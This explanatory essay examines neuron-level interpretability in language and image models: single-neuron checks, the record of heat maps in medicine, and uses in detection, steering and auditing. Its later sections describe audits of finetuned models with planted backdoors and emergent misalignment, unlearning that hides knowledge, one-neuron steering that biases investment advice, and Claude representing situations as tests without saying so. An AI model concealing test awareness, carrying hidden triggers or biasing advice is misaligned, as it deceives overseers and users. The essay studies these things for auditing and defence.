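Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which fits the idea that neurons become more specialised. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold. Nanda's objection concerns combinations of neurons, and the 286,000 neurons in use form about 41 billion pairs. Explaining one choice between two words takes far fewer neurons, as in the circuits for subject-verb agreement, so these totals are closer to the number needed to explain everything the model does on a token.

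The same study found a possible source of error in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. The neurons in an expert looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent to it. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping similar tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token. A separate labelling study to test the 90% figure is also planned.

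The choice of text could also affect that figure. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results come from, and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. BERT's unit 221 seemed to have one clear meaning in each dataset, but that meaning changed between datasets. A neuron with one main role on ordinary web pages could likewise have a different one on the unusual inputs that most need explaining.

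## Checking whether a neuron can be read as one unit

Even if most neurons have one main function, a user who finds a neuron in a circuit still has to check whether that neuron does. Two studies from November 2026 show how. Tigges and colleagues, in the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, traced the circuits that neurons take part in within Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, concentrated on what neurons add to the output.

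Tigges and colleagues began with three reasons single neurons might be the wrong thing to study. Individual neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, so that only groups of neurons or directions in activation space are meaningful. A neuron might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly. The checks below follow roughly that order, which also avoids the work of describing firings that the model hardly uses.

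### Finding the activations that matter

The chess neuron from the section on strongest examples fires mostly on text unrelated to chess, but nearly all of those firings are weak. "Chess" is a fair label if the weak firings barely affect the output, which ablation can test.

Tigges and colleagues ran this test on a whole model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. According to inneratom-ai, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

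Many small contributions can have little combined effect if their output vectors mostly cancel. Suppose the 320 strong neurons each have an activation of 1, the other 3,776 have activations of 0.02, and all the output vectors have a length of 1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the strong neurons add a vector with a length of about √320 = 17.9, and the weak ones add one with a length of about 0.02 × √3,776 = 1.2. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the lengths would be 320 and 75.5, and the weak neurons would matter much more relative to the strong ones. The small rise in loss suggests that the output vectors of the weakly active neurons in Qwen don't usually line up like this.

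The 92.2% figure excludes Qwen's shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. This would fit a shared expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% of them were enough to keep the loss within the same limit. The share of neurons that matter in this one model could therefore be 7.8%, 12% or 18%, depending on which neurons one counts and how one ranks them.

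An average can also hide serious damage to a few tokens. If the loss is normally 2.0, a 2.9% rise brings it to 2.058. If the damage is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%, which few users would notice. If it all falls on 1% of the tokens, the loss on each rises by 5.8, which cuts the correct token's probability by a factor of about 330, for example from 90% to 0.3%. In the second case the model has completely lost some ability, even though the average loss is the same.

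The same study contains a hint of such an effect. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where the gate and up sums are both negative. These are usually weak, so ranking by strength tends to discard them. If reasoning depends on them, treating every weak activation as noise would be a mistake.

Someone explaining one decision can avoid relying on averages by repeating the test on their own prompt. They remove the weak activations and check that the answer and its lead over the alternatives stay about the same. If the answer changes, the explanation has to include some of the weak activations. They should also compare the neuron's activation with its usual range, since an activation can be among the top 320 on one token and still be ordinary for that neuron. A neuron's contribution also depends on the length of its output vector.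 An activation of 0.5 with an output vector of length 10 adds more to the residual stream than an activation of 2 with a vector of length 1.

### Grouping the firings into modes

Even after the weak firings are excluded, the strong ones may look unrelated, and people can disagree about whether two subjects belong together, as they have about cats and cars. Tigges and colleagues therefore group a neuron's firings by what the network does with them and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the result. They then cluster these small circuits, and each cluster is a mode of the neuron.

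Suppose a neuron fires on three passages. For each firing, attribution scores show how much two earlier neurons contributed to it and how much it affected two later neurons.

| Passage | From a "US states" neuron | From a "storms" neuron | To a "places" neuron | To a "damage" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide to Colorado | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Weather report from Colorado | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
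| Tornado warning | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The rows for the travel guide and the weather report have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The tornado warning has a similarity of 0 with the guide and 0.27 with the report. A clustering algorithm that groups rows with a similarity above 0.9 finds two modes, one for Colorado and one for tornadoes. If the cut-off is 0.97, it finds three. Using circuits makes the grouping depend less on what a reader finds similar, but someone still has to choose the cut-off, which affects how many neurons have one mode.

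Tigges and colleagues found a real neuron of this kind, which responds to Colorado and, in a rare second mode, to tornadoes. Since Colorado has plenty of tornadoes, readers might disagree about whether the two form a single theme. A rare mode is also easy to miss. If it accounts for 3% of a neuron's strong firings, a random sample of 20 of those firings will miss it about 54% of the time.

According to the study, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. When a neuron has more than one mode, it has only a few. This result isn't directly comparable with the estimate that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, because the study uses a different model and groups firings by circuit.

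A label that accounts for nearly all of a neuron's causal effect can still be wrong for a single decision. If 3% of a neuron's firings are for tornadoes, and each has the same effect as a Colorado firing, the tornado firings account for 3% of the neuron's overall effect. But only the tornado firings matter for a decision about a tornado warning, so the label "Colorado" would be wrong there.

A neuron with two modes needn't confuse the model, because later neurons can use other signals to tell them apart. The paper examines two circuits where the model does this. A simple version would be

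places = ReLU(n + s − 1)

damage = ReLU(n + w − 1)

where n is the neuron with two modes, s is a neuron for US states and w is a neuron for storms, and each is either 0 or 1. When the text is about Colorado, n and s are 1, so "places" is 1 and "damage" is 0. For a tornado warning, n and w are 1 and the results are reversed. The later neurons get a clear signal in both cases, but a person who looks at n alone can't tell which one it is. The user has to look up the neuron's mode on the prompt in question, which means tracing its neighbours as well.

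This method could also find patterns where there are none, as BERT's annotators did, so Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions. If most random directions also had one dominant mode, a neuron's having one would be weak evidence that it can be read as one unit. Someone checking a single neuron can run the same clustering on a few random directions and see whether the neuron's modes are fewer or clearer.

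The modes are only as reliable as the attribution scores used to find them. If a score overstates one neuron's effect on another, two firings may end up in the wrong clusters. Patching a few of the strongest connections takes little compute and can catch this.

### Testing a description on harder cases

In the same study, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. The researchers then gave the descriptions to other models in several tests.

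In the detection test, a judge model reads the description and decides whether the neuron will fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, which is a good result, but the alternative was random text, an easy contrast. Suppose the Colorado neuron fires on 100 test passages, 97 about Colorado and 3 about tornadoes. The table shows how often each of three descriptions would lead to the right answer on these passages and 100 random ones, assuming that two of the random passages mention another US state.

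| Description | Against random text | Against text about other states | On the tornado passages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 97.5% | 48.5% | 0% |
| Colorado | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Colorado or tornadoes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three descriptions look excellent when tested against random text. Passages about Utah or Wyoming show that "US states" is far too broad, and only a separate score for the tornado passages shows that "Colorado" is incomplete. The researchers also tested classifying passages by mode. This should be harder than distinguishing passages that make the neuron fire from random text, because passages from every mode make it fire.

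An accuracy of 95% also means less when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. The neuron then actually fires on fewer than 2% of the passages where the judge predicts it will. The description can still be correct, but anyone using it to search a large collection of text would need to check the results.

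Simulation asks more of a description, because a model has to predict the activation at every token. Instead of using correlation, Tigges and colleagues scored this with a relative of OpenAI's ablation score, which measures how much of the damage from ablating the neuron the simulated activations repair:

recovery = (loss when ablated − loss when simulated) / (loss when ablated − lowest achievable loss)

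For strong activations, the descriptions recovered 73% of the damage that the test could restore. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, ablation raises it to 2.10, and the best possible simulation would bring it back to 2.02. Recovering 73% of the restorable 0.08 would lower the loss by about 0.058, which is 58% of the total damage.

The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, because a coincidence in the corpus wouldn't help an agent write a stronger example. But a description that is too narrow can also pass this test. An agent that knew only about Colorado could exceed the corpus maximum without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

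All of these tests are easier to pass for strong firings. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger a firing is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. They say that some neurons are polysemantic, and they do not claim that every neuron has a single meaning. For a single decision, the most informative test is to write several versions of the prompt, each with one detail changed, and use the neuron's description to predict its activation on each before running the model.

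### Reading what the neuron adds

Everything so far depends on finding the right inputs, and the possible inputs are endless. A neuron's output is simpler because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

Because the final matrix alone shows only the vector's direct effect, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which includes an estimate of what later layers do with it. thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, explains it as the average causal effect that changes in the residual stream have on the model's eventual outputs, across a wide variety of contexts. In symbols, for layer i,

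J(i) = average of ∂r(final, t′) / ∂r(i, t)

where r(i, t) is the residual stream after layer i at token t, and r(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. J(i) is a table of numbers, the Jacobian, that turns a small change at layer i into the average change at the end. Apart from a normalisation step, the lens multiplies a vector by J(i) and then by the final matrix to get a score for each token.

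Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the final matrix uses the first as the score for "Mary" and the second as the score for "John". On average, the later layers keep both coordinates and add twice the first to the second. A neuron that adds (3, 0) seems to promote only "Mary" when we apply the final matrix directly. But the later layers turn (3, 0) into (3, 6) on average, so the J-lens gives "Mary" a score of 3 and "John" a score of 6.

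One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" when the prompt asks about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic. "John" doesn't appear in the automatic description from Choi and colleagues, which covers when the neuron activates.

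The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector with a minus sign. If the vector is (−1, 0) and the activation is −3, the neuron adds (3, 0). A user who read the output vector without checking the activation's sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron works against "John".

Whether this neuron has one role or two depends on the method. It has one if we judge by its output, since it adds "John" both times. If we group its firings by circuit, it could have two, because the earlier neurons that drive it may well differ between a question about software and one about the Bible. Neither answer is wrong, but a percentage of neurons with "one role" means little without the rule used to count roles.

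A worse problem would be a neuron whose output vector combines two unrelated concepts. If the vector contained both "John" and "trumpet", the neuron would also push the model towards trumpets whenever it answered the question about the Gospel, and other neurons would have to cancel this. Superposition predicts such interference. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If the same rate held in a circuit of 200 neurons, about two or fewer would do this, which is few enough for a user to examine by hand.

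The result is encouraging, but it covers only a sample, and a person or a model still has to decide which concepts are unrelated. The lens also averages over contexts, so it can miss an effect that changes sign. If later layers turn a neuron's output into +4 for "John" in half of all texts and −4 in the other half, the average is 0, and the neuron appears to have no effect on "John" in either half. The lens expresses everything in tokens, and according to thezvi, sufficiently automatic tasks do not appear in the space of concepts that it picks out. A neuron with a blank reading may therefore still be important. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and a user should at least test by switching the neuron off.

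### Comparing neurons in different layers

A circuit usually has neurons from many layers, and a direction that means "John" in one layer may not mean the same in another. Earlier researchers had found that representations seem to change as they pass through a model. If every layer represented concepts differently, a user would have to work out what the directions mean in each layer separately.

Moving a neuron's output to another layer tests whether its meaning depends on the layer. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 outputs a vector that raises the logit of "John" by 2. If adding the same vector at layer 20 also raises the logit by about 2, the later layers treat it in much the same way in both cases. If the effect disappears, or the vector raises the logit of another name instead, its meaning depends on the layer. Shone and Dunlap found that outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most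 layers, which makes it reasonable to compare readings from different parts of a circuit. There may be exceptions, so a user can repeat the test for any neuron central to the explanation.

A neuron's output can have the same meaning across layers even though different layers respond to different inputs. Two neurons that both add "John" may activate on different inputs, so the circuit should treat them as separate units.

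### When a fact has no neuron of its own

A clearly readable neuron may still be a small part of the decision. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the correct answer's lead, and the rest of the model lowers it by 2, leaving a lead of 3. Removing any one neuron reduces the lead to 2.5, and the answer doesn't change until seven are removed. Someone who ablated the ten neurons separately and looked only at the answer would conclude that none of them mattered.

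The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are readable even though they are distributed across several neurons. An explanation for a user would therefore list the neurons and the share each contributed to the answer.

Almost any concept from history, religion or names has some connection with the author of a Gospel, so a judge could call it "related". Chen's shuffling control, which shows a judge the neurons for one fact beside a different fact, would help here too. If the judge still often finds them related, the concepts are too general to explain why the model gave this particular answer.

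### Text that the checks never saw

A neuron can pass all of these checks and still behave differently on text unlike the samples. testingthewaters argues that this matters because developers keep discovering unexpected behaviour in models they have already released, and they hope interpretability will explain or even predict it. A theory that explains only familiar text, however accurately, is of little use for that.

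Even a large corpus can miss a rare mode. A mode that occurs on average once in 10 billion tokens has about a 37% chance of being absent from a corpus of that size. Even if it occurs ten times, a program that clusters a sample can easily miss those firings among millions of others. But a service that processed a trillion similar tokens a day would trigger the mode about 100 times. The mode would also be much more common if someone deliberately wrote text to trigger it.

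testingthewaters proposes testing patterns that a model must learn from the prompt by showing it a series of observations from a randomly generated process with hidden states and asking it to predict the next one. No neuron could have learned that pattern during training. testingthewaters also suggests testing strange tokens that make models behave erratically, and the system prompts and written principles that developers give special weight in later training. A neuron labelled "legal language" might do something quite different when it responds to a model's own instructions.

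The figures of 92.2%, 95% and 73% all come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and may not apply to other models. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron is in a Llama model of a different design, which makes it less likely that readable neurons are unique to Qwen. testingthewaters thinks at least some of the Goodfire work should carry over to commercial models, but points out that nobody outside the companies can check this while the architectures remain private.

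The essay's most useful suggestion is to test whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone. Suppose a model refuses a request, and its circuit contains neurons labelled "weapon" and "refusal". If the request mentions a weapon, most people would have predicted the refusal without looking at any neurons. A better trial uses 50 unusual requests and two groups of people, one that sees only the prompts and one that also sees the neurons' activations and labels. If both groups predict the refusals equally well, the labels may be correct, but they haven't helped anyone predict the model's behaviour.

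## What these explanations have achieved in practice

Signs that an explanation is useful include letting people predict what a model will do on new inputs, as in the proposed trial with refusals, revealing a fault nobody knew about, or working better than a simpler method. Many published successes meet a lower standard, because the researchers planted a fault and then checked whether the explanation pointed to it. This is a fair first test of a method, but the researchers already know what to look for.

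### A source tag in photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known discovery of a fault that nobody had planted. It compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers and then takes a weighted sum. Both recognised horses about equally well.

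Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation showed that a neural network and an older classifier recognised horses in photographs in different ways. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's often highlighted a bottom corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it labelled the photograph "horse".

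An accuracy score can't reveal that a classifier relies on tags if the test and training photographs come from the same source. Suppose one classifier recognises 80% of all horses, while another recognises every horse in photographs with a tag and 75% of the rest. If a fifth of the photographs have tags, the second classifier's accuracy is also 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. Their accuracies would differ only on photographs from another source.

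Reading thousands of heat maps would take too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the maps to a common size and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm. The maps for "horse" fell into four groups. One showed horses and riders, another showed hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. A person then had to look at only a few examples from each group.

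The faulty classifier wasn't a neural network, but heat maps have revealed similar faults in neural networks. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts Over Signal*, examined networks that seemed to diagnose COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters radiographers use to mark left and right on an X-ray. The positive X-rays had mostly come from different sources than the negative ones, so these details helped to tell them apart.

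A simpler way to find shortcuts is to test the network on X-rays from another hospital, and its accuracy did fall there. But DeGrave and colleagues showed that this test isn't enough, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. If both hospitals use a separate machine for their sickest patients, a network that recognises the machine will still score well. A heat map can raise suspicion in such a case.

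### When nobody knows what to look for

The source tag was an easy fault to spot once somebody looked at the maps. It was visible, it was in a corner where there was no horse, and it appeared in many of the photographs being explained. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied harder cases in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on these cues. They then made three comparisons:

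- On images with the cue, does the faulty network's map highlight the cue?
- On ordinary images, does the faulty network's map differ from a sound network's map?
- On images with the cue, does a sound network's map wrongly suggest that it relies on the cue?

The comparison on ordinary images matters most to someone who doesn't know about the cue, because they have no reason to collect images that contain it. The methods were ineffective in this situation. They did particularly badly with the blurred background, which isn't surprising, since a heat map can highlight a place but can't show that the blur there mattered. Some maps also indicated a problem in networks that had none.

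Rare cues are also easy to miss. If 1 image in 500 contains the cue, a random sample of 20 images has a 96% chance of not including it. Clustering all the maps helps, but only if the maps highlight the cue when it is present.

People also notice a fault more easily when an experiment leads them towards it. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing the explanations, and 25 did afterwards. However, the students saw the same photographs twice, and no comparison group had the extra time without the explanations.

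In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to judge whether a dog classifier was ready for sale. The participants relied mainly on whether its answers were right and failed to identify defective models from the heat maps. They would therefore probably have missed a defective model that still gave the right answers.

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

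Makers of medical software often present heat maps as showing where the disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well they do this in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*. Radiologists outlined ten conditions on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. The researchers measured how much each heat-map method's highlighted area overlapped with the outlines, and how often its highest-scoring pixel fell inside them.

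All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on areas of disease that were small or had complicated shapes. It did better when the classifier was more confident.

Grad-CAM has difficulty with small areas partly because its grid is coarse, a limit that radiologists don't face when they outline an area by hand. Suppose an abnormality measures 20 by 20 pixels and each grid cell covers 32 by 32. Even if the map highlights only the correct cell, the overlap score (IoU) is just 400 / 1,024 = 0.39.

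A map that misses the disease may still be faithful to the classifier. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map should highlight the tube. The map would then overlap poorly with the radiologists' outline, which would be a useful warning about the classifier. Poor overlap therefore can't show whether the map or the classifier is at fault, but it does mean that a doctor shouldn't use the coloured area as an outline of the disease.

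In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) compared eight heat map methods with networks trained to locate disease in medical images. All eight methods were less accurate than the trained networks. Each also failed at least one further test, such as whether its maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, or whether two networks trained for the same task produced similar maps. Training a network to locate disease requires images that experts have already marked, which are slow and expensive to produce, so a heat map may still be the only option for a rare disease.

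### Whether heat maps improve people's decisions

Controlled studies usually find small benefits or none. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 64 people examples of a classifier's answers and asked them to predict its answers on new photographs. Participants were right 60.7% of the time when the examples came with heat maps and 55.1% when they didn't.

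The benefit also depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran experiments with 1,150 participants for *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Heat maps helped people predict the answers of two classifiers, one that used the background to tell huskies from wolves and one that identified leaves. They didn't help with a more varied set of ImageNet photographs. If a classifier fails because it misinterprets the right part of the picture, people can learn little about the error from a map that highlights that part.

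In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether a classifier's answer was right. Heat maps helped no more than the simpler method of showing the most similar photographs from the training set. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the classifier alone. The automatic scores that researchers use to rank heat maps were also poor predictors of how much a map helped.

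In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas used an age-guessing experiment to separate the effect of a model's explanation from that of its prediction. People guessed more accurately after seeing the model's estimate, but adding a heat map made no significant difference to their accuracy or their trust in the model, even when the map was random. Without a group that sees only the prediction, researchers could easily credit the heat map with an improvement that came from the prediction.

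Doctors bring more knowledge to a heat map, but the effects are still modest. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing trouble. Some of the AI predictions shown to the clinicians came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without any predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

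| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model's prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard model's prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model's prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased model's prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, the heat map raised diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 67. With the biased model, it was supposed to reveal that the model was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but it recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that improvement wasn't statistically significant.

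*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which ten eye doctors graded 1,796 photographs of the retina. The doctors detected 79.4% of moderate or worse cases on their own, 87.5% with the model's predictions, and 88.7% with both predictions and heat maps. They correctly cleared 96.6%, 96.1% and 95.5% of patients without moderate or worse disease, respectively. If 100 patients in 1,000 have moderate or worse disease, adding heat maps to the predictions finds about one more of them and raises about five more false alarms. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but the heat maps did significantly reduce the doctors' accuracy on patients with no disease at all, perhaps because coloured patches can make a healthy retina look diseased.

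Marking a region can also make advice more persuasive, whether the advice is right or wrong. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians simulated advice about chest X-rays. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the relevant region marked were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a similar past case. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

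Explanations may work better when they name the features they highlight. In a 2025 eye-tracking study of melanoma diagnosis by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of moles and melanomas. The system marked a region and described what it had found there in dermatologists' own terms. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with a system that gave only its prediction. An earlier study with 116 clinicians had found more confidence and trust but no further gain in accuracy. When the feature is named, a doctor can check it against the image instead of guessing which of several features in a coloured patch the model used.

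### Written words that fool an image model

Nobody seems to have run comparable trials in which doctors or other users make decisions using neuron labels. The evidence that studying neurons is useful comes mainly from researchers who did so to investigate a model. In one case, they correctly predicted that adding noodles to new images of a frying pan would make the model mistake it for a wok.

OpenAI researchers found that the image model CLIP has a neuron that responds to both spiders and the written word "spider". If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on another object should make the model identify the object as that thing. The researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. The probability of "Granny Smith" fell from 85.6% to almost zero, and that of "iPod" rose to 99.7%. Similarly, a neuron for money responded to both piggy banks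 and dollar signs, and drawing dollar signs over a poodle made the model classify it as a piggy bank.

Nobody had planted this weakness, and anyone with a pen could exploit it. Examining the neurons also helped identify which words or symbols to try. Someone could have found the weakness by testing photographs of labelled objects, but only if they had a reason to run that test. This is one of the clearest examples of a neuron's top images leading to a prediction that proved correct.

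### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.8

In 2024, many language models ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.8. Transluce investigated this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Monitor, an interface it built on its automatic neuron descriptions. The user selects part of a conversation, and the tool lists the neurons that were unusually active there or that contributed to a chosen part of the answer. Choi and colleagues explain that because the descriptions are in words, the tool can search for neurons by meaning, group related ones and edit them together.

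The groups included neurons described as relating to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Both suggest a reason for the mistake, because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model gave the right answer, and its accuracy also improved on a wider set of similar comparisons.

The mistake was already well known, but the explanation suggested a cause that few people would have guessed. The intervention is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the mistake, but weaker evidence that the model was treating the numbers as verses, because there are only two possible answers. If 9.11 leads by 0.3 logits, removing any group of neurons that adds more than 0.3 to its lead will change the answer, whatever the group's label. Switching off equally many other neurons that were just as active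 would show how easily this happens.

The explanation also makes predictions that need no access to the neurons:

| Numbers to compare | Larger number | Later verse | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9:11 | frequent mistakes |
| 9.2 and 9.7 | 9.7 | 9:7 | few mistakes |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | 9:80, if it existed | few mistakes |
| 250.8 and 250.11 | 250.8 | neither exists | fewer mistakes than for 9.8 and 9.11 |

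The last row is the most informative, because no book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters and no month is numbered 250. If the model makes just as many mistakes there, it may be comparing 8 with 11 as whole numbers, as people do with software versions. Someone who only needs correct answers may be able to ignore the neurons and write both numbers with the same number of decimal places, as the third row suggests.

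### Finding harmful text and changing behaviour

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other tools on practical safety tasks. They used models with public weights and chose neurons in advance from the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings. An AI agent chose the neurons in some tests, while in others a simple search picked those whose descriptions were closest to the subject.

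| Task | Compared with | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering the model | Trained steering methods | About as good |

A keyword search for "bomb" also finds recipes for bath bombs, and it misses instructions for making an explosive if they never use the word. A neuron that responds to explosives can take the surrounding words into account, because earlier layers have processed them. But a trained classifier can combine evidence from every neuron, and its training reduces its errors, which helps explain why it usually performs best.

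Neurons are therefore most useful for detection when there are no labelled examples, as might happen when a new kind of misuse appears. Once there are enough examples, a trained classifier is usually the better choice. A fair trial should also include asking a language model whether the text is harmful, since many people would now try that first.

To steer a model, the user adds a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, whether or not the text would have activated the neuron. Other methods have to learn a suitable direction from examples, such as pairs of polite and rude replies. Steering with the output vector gives similar results without this step. It also works in texts where the neuron would normally be inactive, which supports the idea that the output vector has a stable meaning.

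Steering can have a powerful effect on a model's output without explaining its ordinary decisions. *It's not you, it's your AI*, a post in the klementoninvesting newsletter, describes a 2026 study by Park and colleagues of five families of open models, including Qwen3, Llama 4 and Gemma 4. In each model, the researchers found one neuron whose activation they could change to switch the recommendation for a share or a whole portfolio, without changing the prompt or the weights. This supports the claim that somebody who controls an open model can bias its advice by changing one neuron. It doesn't support the newsletter's broader conclusion that every language model gives biased investment advice. To show that an unaltered model is biased, one would need to compare its advice across similar companies or clients.

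### Auditing models after further training

Shone and Dunlap also looked for hidden behaviour in finetuned models, which are models that somebody has trained further for a particular purpose. They used three kinds of test model:

- Models with a backdoor, which behave normally until the prompt contains a certain trigger.
- Models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects.
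- Models that had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with that trait.

The auditing method compares each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Further training changes the weights but leaves the neurons in place, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 has an obvious counterpart. Autoencoders trained separately on the two models, however, may have no matching features. If finetuning mostly reuses what neurons already do, as Shone and Dunlap found, descriptions of the original model's neurons also remain useful.

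Suppose a model secretly recommends one brand of car whenever a prompt mentions rain. An auditor who compares it with the original model might find that the neurons that changed most had descriptions about weather and car makers. This would greatly reduce the number of prompts to try, though it wouldn't reveal the whole behaviour. The auditor wouldn't need to see the training data or guess the trigger first.

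Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. However, the faults were planted, and an auditor of a test model can assume there is something to find. In a real audit, the largest changes might come from harmless training, such as teaching the model a new format for its answers. The method also requires the original model, which the developer may not provide. A useful next test would mix faulty models with harmless ones and count the false alarms.

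The study also found that most of the unlearning methods it tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) gives the figure as 14 of 23 public models.

Anthropic used a related method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In the audit, the descriptions helped diagnose behaviour relevant to safety and indicated that Claude sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so this is stronger evidence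 of practical value than a success on a test model.

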